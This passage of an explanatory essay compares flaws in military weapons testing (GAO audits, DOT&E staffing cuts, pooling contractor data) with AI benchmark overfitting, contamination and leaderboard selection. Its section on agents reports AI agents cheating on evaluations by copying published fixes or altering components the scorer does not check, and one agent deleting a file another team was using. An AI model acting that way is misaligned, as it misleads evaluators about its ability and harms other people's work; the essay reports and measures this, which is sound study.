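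GAO did not extend its findings to nuclear systems or to weapons that had not yet reached the full-production decision. It also couldn't say whether testing had improved since Congress created DOT&E in 1983, because it had no comparable set of older tests. The result is fairly strong for the group of ten. If three of the ten had been free of significant problems, a random draw of six would have missed all three about 3 percent of the time. The draw wasn't random, but the criteria had no obvious bias toward badly tested systems.

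### Earlier complaints and later disputes

An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986), found the same problems. It reviewed more than 60 reports published since 1970, by GAO and others, and classified their criticisms of operational testing. It counted 32 cases of unrealistic testing, 25 of missing or unclear objectives and criteria, 27 of inadequate test resources, and 22 of outdated, incomplete or inaccurate test reports. In 41 cases, officials had approved production before operational testing had started or finished.

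GAO also examined six recently deployed systems, all different from the six from 1988. The Army's test report on a rocket launcher, for example, had not adequately explained the significance of its ammunition trailer tipping over at normal speeds when fully loaded.

The 1986 counts show that these faults were long-standing and recurred in many kinds of programs, but not how common they were. Nobody counted the sound tests, and reports on testing are more likely to exist where someone suspected a problem. GAO had picked the six deployed systems partly because Congress had already taken an interest in them.

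GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) is more reassuring than the earlier reviews. It found that DOT&E oversaw 454 programs between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and that military officials named only 42 with serious disputes over operational testing. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one. Many of the disputes ended in DOT&E's favor, although some military officials thought it had asked for more testing than necessary.

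A program without a dispute may still have had an easy test if DOT&E missed the problem or agreed to tolerate it. But the 2015 findings suggest that the office had gained influence since 1988, when GAO found no sign that it had influenced three of the six production decisions except by supporting them.

### Breakdowns in two kinds of test

None of these audits measured the difference between controlled and realistic tests, but DOT&E did so for reliability, or how often equipment breaks down. Its director, Thomas Christie, wrote in the *Annual Report FY 2004* that reliability appeared two to four times worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, and in some cases more than ten times worse. At the usual ratio, a vehicle that ran 400 hours between failures in developmental testing would run 100 to 200 hours with soldiers using it.

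Christie attributed the gap to the greater stress that operational tests put on equipment, which exposes kinds of failure that developmental tests miss. Scoring may also have contributed. In 1988, GAO had found contractors helping to score reliability data, and in some cases a mission failure was counted as only a maintenance action. If that happened more often in developmental tests, it would explain part of the gap.

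This comparison covers breakdowns, not recognition, so dividing a 90 percent detection rate by four would make no sense. Dust and rough handling can double the number of failures without affecting how well the software tells a tank from a truck. The same report gives a reason to expect a different pattern for recognition. DOT&E assessed 14 systems that year and found seven unsuitable, a verdict that includes reliability, but only two ineffective, meaning that they could not do their job. A serious recognition failure would normally count under effectiveness. There seems to be no public figure comparing developmental and operational recognition results across many programs.

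### The test office since 2025

In its December 2025 audit, GAO examined the Pentagon's testing policies instead of test results. It wrote that programs regularly start from unrealistic plans, including "optimistic assumptions" about how they will do in tests. The policies for the most expensive kinds of program mostly lacked the practices GAO recommends, such as involving testers early and getting repeated feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations by August 2026.

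The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated May 27, began the 2025 cuts to DOT&E's staff. It said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Authorized civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO's staffing figures show a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

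The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that some programs had ended or merged and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight.

DOT&E kept its main legal power, which is to approve the operational test plans of major programs. That power doesn't automatically extend to the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. A separate Pentagon memo of November 2025 called for less test oversight to field weapons faster.

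Congress has pushed back through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Lawmakers also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

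### Pooling contractor data

The smaller office also plans to use more data from the companies whose weapons it judges. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office will try to collect data throughout a program's life, including from contractor tests, to support its operational assessments. The office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

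Throwing away usable data is wasteful when a single flight can cost $100 million, as the 1997 sensor test did. Contractors often run many more trials than an operational test can, and under more varied conditions. Testers can also use the data to choose their own trials. If a company's results show that its software performs poorly on tanks seen from behind, the operational test should include plenty of those.

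The larger sample may give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose soldiers using a system find 16 of 20 targets in an operational test, and the contractor found 171 of 180 on its own range.

| Data used (invented) | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test only | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Both tests, pooled | 93.5% | 89% to 96% |

Pooling shrinks the interval from 34 points to 7, but the new interval excludes the 80 percent that the soldiers achieved. Nine-tenths of the pooled trials come from the contractor's range, so the result mostly reflects performance there. An analyst could give each contractor trial one-tenth of the weight of an operational trial, lowering the estimate to 87 percent. The estimate then depends on the chosen weight, however, and officials in a program under pressure will have reasons to prefer a high one. The analyst should at least fix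 the weight before seeing the results.

A better method is to include the difference between the two kinds of test in the statistical model. The contractor's trials can then help estimate how much rain or distance lowers the detection rate, while the soldiers' trials determine its overall level. This works only if the two tests share some conditions and rain affects the system in roughly the same way in both. In its report, DOT&E supports careful statistical design and combining data from independent tests, so it at least recognizes that pooling requires more than adding up hits.

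Statistics can't correct for runs that a company leaves out or scores generously. In 1988, GAO listed combining data from disparate sources among the practices that had frequently let a system appear to meet its requirements. Contractors can also influence a test while it is under way. During Aquila's operational test, a contractor's technician entered the crew area uninvited and advised the crew mid-mission. The law bars contractor employees from operational tests, but pooling data would still let results from the company's own tests into the assessment.

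The failures a contractor reports are more credible than the successes. If software misses a quarter of the tanks on a range its developers chose, it will probably do no better in an unfamiliar forest, and the company had no reason to invent the misses. Pooling test results across programs is therefore a fairly safe way to find faults but a much riskier way to estimate a detection rate in combat.

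Either use requires people who can check the records. The 2025 reorganization ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months. A small office may need contractor data more because it can oversee fewer tests, but it will also have more trouble noticing when a run is missing.

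### Which programs auditors see

Auditors tend to review the programs Congress asks about, and Congress tends to ask about programs in trouble. Even if every audit is accurate, the audits as a group can therefore give a badly wrong impression of how common flawed testing is. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 20 have badly flawed tests, and auditors examine 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80. They would report flawed testing in three-quarters of their audits, although only one-fifth of all the programs have it.

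The 2015 case studies are the most selective of these reviews, because GAO chose them from programs already known for disputes. The 1988 audit is much less selective, and may even have excluded some of the worst weapons because it covered only those that had reached a production decision. DOT&E's totals are less selective still, because they cover every system on which it reported to Congress before full production. By 2004, DOT&E had found 36 of 126 systems (29 percent) less than suitable. That is a serious failure rate, but much lower than audits of troubled programs would lead readers to expect, and it too is weak evidence about recognition.

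Secrecy creates a second selection bias, and its direction is harder to guess. An army may classify a good recognition result to keep an enemy from learning what the sensor can see, or a bad one to keep the enemy from learning how to hide. The public record could therefore be missing successes as well as failures. GAO published the 1988 audit in two versions, and the unclassified one omits many details of the unrealistic test conditions. By counting problems across programs, GAO could still publish a general finding without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. Auditors with security clearances could do the same for recognition claims, preferably with programs drawn at random.

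Recent decisions have mostly removed unfavorable evidence from public view. In the summer of 2026, DOT&E withdrew annual reports going back 25 years, which described weapons' deficiencies as well as their successes. The concern was that other countries could use AI to find American vulnerabilities in the reports, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. POGO, a watchdog group, has kept copies and argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. The Pentagon also blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in two decades, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). Companies can still announce their successes, so future readers may see a record biased toward good results.

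## Comparison with benchmark overfitting in AI evaluation

Companies that sell AI models also advertise high scores on tests they know well. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and critics suspect that they have the same faults as weapons demonstrations. This is easier to check for AI models because outsiders can run most commercial models and write new tests for them. Researchers have therefore measured several effects that secrecy hides in target recognition.

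### Leaked answers and shared ground

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real bugs from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which is counted as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Because the projects are public, the developers' fix may be in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

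In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in models whose makers keep their training data secret. They gave each model fragments of code from a project and counted how often it continued them with a rare word that the context did not suggest. A model that did this often had probably trained on that project. They then counted a task as contaminated if the developers' fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

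By this method, every closed model analyzed had trained on every project in the two benchmarks examined. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task version of SWE-bench that people had screened for unclear or unfair tasks. Only 174 of the 500 tasks counted as clean for its leading entry.

| Time an engineer would need | Solved, all tasks | Solved, clean tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
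| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (79%) | 130 of 174 (75%) |

On the tasks of one to four hours, each of the top ten entries lost at least 20 percent of its original rate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 25 clean tasks, a score of 36 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 20 to 55 percent, which includes the original 45. The ten results are also not independent, since the entries faced largely the same tasks and seven of them used models from one family. The clean tasks may also be harder, because developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of them.

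The overall relative drop was 42.5 percent for models from 2023 and 5.2 percent for models from 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still reflects real progress.

A leaked fix helps a model more directly than shared grass helps a radar classifier, because the fix is the whole answer and the grass at a test range is only a clue to which vehicle stood there. The closest coding equivalent of the background-only control is an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025), which *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes. Models had to name the file that contained a bug without seeing the project's code. They were right up to 76 percent of the time on the benchmark and up to 53 percent on projects outside it. The 53 percent suggests that models can often infer the file from the bug report, so memory can explain only part of the 76 percent.

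*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, compared the agents' passing solutions with the original code and found little word-for-word overlap. That rules out simple copying, but Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. According to *SWE Atlas*, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination, while Anthropic leaves out problems that show signs of memorization. Outsiders have to trust a company's method when it decides which of its own results to exclude, even if the exclusions probably lower the score.

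### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by user votes. A user types a question and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organizers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, and Google had ten.

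Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names to measure the benefit of extra submissions. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is due to chance. Each rating had a 95 percent interval of roughly 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical copies with that precision, the highest rating would be about 22 points above the true one, by the usual selection formula. This is only an illustration, because Meta's variants weren't identical and may have received more votes.

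The 38-point gap is harder to interpret because one version may really have been better. Releasing the better of two versions is ordinary product development, and a contractor does nothing wrong by flying the better of two prototypes. The published score is inflated only by the luck involved in the choice, and fresh votes on the released version would remove that inflation.

Models can also adapt to the test itself, which fresh votes would not correct. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, which uses similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little for other tasks. Testing private variants also gives a company more of this data, because each variant receives users' questions. A contractor that returns repeatedly to one test range similarly gets more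 chances at a lucky run and more images of the ground.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed that the site was showing its models too rarely. Readers don't have to rely on the authors' good faith, because their experiment with identical copies is simple enough for a rival to repeat. The same test would be much harder to run on a weapon, because the government would have to buy the same system twice without knowing it.

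### Full marks on a fixed list

Radar researchers kept using the ten MSTAR vehicles after their networks had reached 99 percent accuracy. Coding benchmarks have reached the same point much faster. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026 was 97 percent, and the testing site vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

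Its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, was soon in a similar position. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or dropped 480. The revised version has 642 tasks, including a set of 51 hard ones.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
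| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The top two models differ by only two tasks on the full set, so their order there means nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the full set but 29 points lower on the hard tasks. A buyer with difficult work who relied on the overall score would choose the wrong model, as could happen to a buyer of target recognition systems who relied on a range test made up mostly of tanks in the open. Gemini and Sonnet ran with different agent software, which may explain some of the gap.

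A benchmark can be saturated without being overfitted. During these tests the agents had no internet access, the fixes were missing from the projects' stored history, and Dan and colleagues graded each solution in a clean copy of the environment. The best models still solved nearly everything. The training data could have contained some of the fixes, but 642 bugs in large programs are a much broader sample than 14 vehicles on two ranges. The models' ability is real for this type of task, but the score doesn't measure how much further it extends, just as a perfect score on ten vehicle types gives no information about an eleventh.

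The repairs also show that benchmark errors can make a system look worse than it is. About 400 of the 480 faulty tasks had defects that could fail a correct solution, such as a hidden test for a behavior the instructions never mentioned. Only 56 had defects that made a task too easy. Similarly, *Cross-Context Verification* reports that OpenAI examined 138 failures of its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified and blamed 59.4 percent of them on faulty tests. In GAO's 1988 audit of weapons testing, by contrast, the errors mostly made the weapon look better than it was. The difference may be partly because benchmark maintainers study failures closely, since strong models have few of them left, while a military service has little reason to investigate a success.

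### Tests rebuilt from scratch

The most direct way to measure overfitting to a benchmark is to build a second one the same way and see how much scores fall. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for two famous sets of labeled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures. It followed the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10.

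The 2019 paper attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning models to the old test. If tuning had been the cause, the newest models should have lost some of their lead on the new photographs. Instead, the ranking stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new. The main cause was therefore probably distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use, even though the experimenters had tried hard to avoid one.

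A rebuilt arithmetic test showed a different pattern. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

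A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways.

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, and guessing would give 20 percent.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
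- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models' accuracy was lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that memorization was one cause among several. Models that overfitted could still solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it solved more than half of them.

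The leading models may have shown little overfitting because their makers removed GSM8k from the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve new problems without relying on it. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

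The two rebuilt tests suggest a way to interpret a fall in scores. Every model lost accuracy on the new ImageNet, which points to a harder test, but only some did on GSM1k, which is hard to explain except by what they had learned beforehand. A military evaluator could apply the same reasoning by testing several companies' software on a new range. If one company's detection rate falls sharply and the others stay about the same, that company probably tuned its software to the old range. If every company's rate falls, the new range might be harder, or all the companies might have trained on the same images.

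The rebuilt AI tests were designed to change only the items, so these drops are not comparable with the much larger ones that Shaya found in new scenes. A radar equivalent of GSM1k would use radar images of the same types of vehicle on another flat, grassy field.

### The Air Force recognizer of 2021

One military case from the same period resembles the ImageNet result more than the arithmetic one. In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right "maybe about 25 percent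 of the time."

The 90 percent was the program's confidence in its answers on the new data, and Simpson gave no success rate for the original conditions. People still often cite the result as a fall from 90 to 25 percent. The headline encourages this reading, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated that headline in its news digest that month. In 2026, Military Times described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One's report concerns a test.

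The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the case can't show which change lowered the accuracy. The angle alone could have been enough, since Shaya's radar networks lost most of their accuracy when they were trained at a shallow angle and tested at a steep one. But Simpson's figure is hard to compare with any other, because he did not give the number of images, the false alarm rate or the number of possible answers.

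The account is still credible as a report of failure, since a general responsible for the technology had no obvious reason to make it look worse. He blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data, but he did not think it should give up on such software. He worried most about the program's 90 percent confidence. A commander who believed that figure would expect 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications and would get about 75.

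### Agents that look for the scorer

A recognizer from the 1990s could exploit only what was in the images, and only an engineer could tune it to the test. Many current AI models work as agents, which run commands, read files and search the web, so they can look for the answers themselves. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. Other agents, cut off from the internet, altered software components outside the code they were supposed to fix, and the original scoring program did not detect the changes.

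The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan released in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists much higher rates for some other agents, including 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

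The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8), so small differences between models mean little. The difference between 1 and 60 percent is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which should prevent developers from training on them. According to Faisal, the company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

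Other testers have found cheating in more difficult settings. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, which ran each model 475 times, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ. All such rates also exclude any cheating that the testers failed to detect.

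A cheating rate doesn't show how far a score is inflated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) estimated the inflation for 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The second figure is a lower limit on their ability, because an agent that looked up an answer might have managed without it. The coding results suggest that this is often true, since the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks, about two-thirds, when Dan and colleagues blocked access to the copied fixes. Similarly, the radar networks that could have relied on the grass could usually also recognize the vehicle itself.

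Withholding the test images from the company was enough when the software could only process an image. An agent may be able to cheat by reaching the answer key or the scoring program during the test, even if its developers never saw either. The evaluator therefore has to isolate the agent as well as the data, and check how the agent arrived at its answers.

### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

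Forecasting contests avoid leaked answers. Contestants estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result, and the organizers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. A model can't have memorized an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and there is no answer file for an agent to find.

AI systems now do very well in these contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. People held second and third place, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, had come third in the spring Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

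Luck helps decide who wins any contest with many entrants, so comparing fixed teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. In the individual rankings, people still held the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, so the near-tie applies to the best bots and not to typical ones.

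These results show that high AI scores do not come mostly from leaked tests. Forecasting well on new questions requires some general skill, and the improvement since 2025 happened on questions that nobody could have answered in advance. A contest's choice of questions can still favor some entrants, and bots that can see other people's forecasts may gain by copying them.

Coding benchmarks can get part of the same protection by using only tasks that appeared after a model's training cutoff. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks, but LiveCodeBench Pro, which added a set every quarter, published its last one for July to September 2025. Adding tasks costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's.

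For target recognition, the equivalent would be to freeze the software before collecting the test images. The evaluator would choose the place, the vehicles and the flight path only after the freeze. As with a forecasting question, the answers could not leak during development because they would not exist yet. Such a test would cost far more than writing 1,205 arithmetic problems, and its results would hold only for the kinds of ground and weather the evaluator chose.
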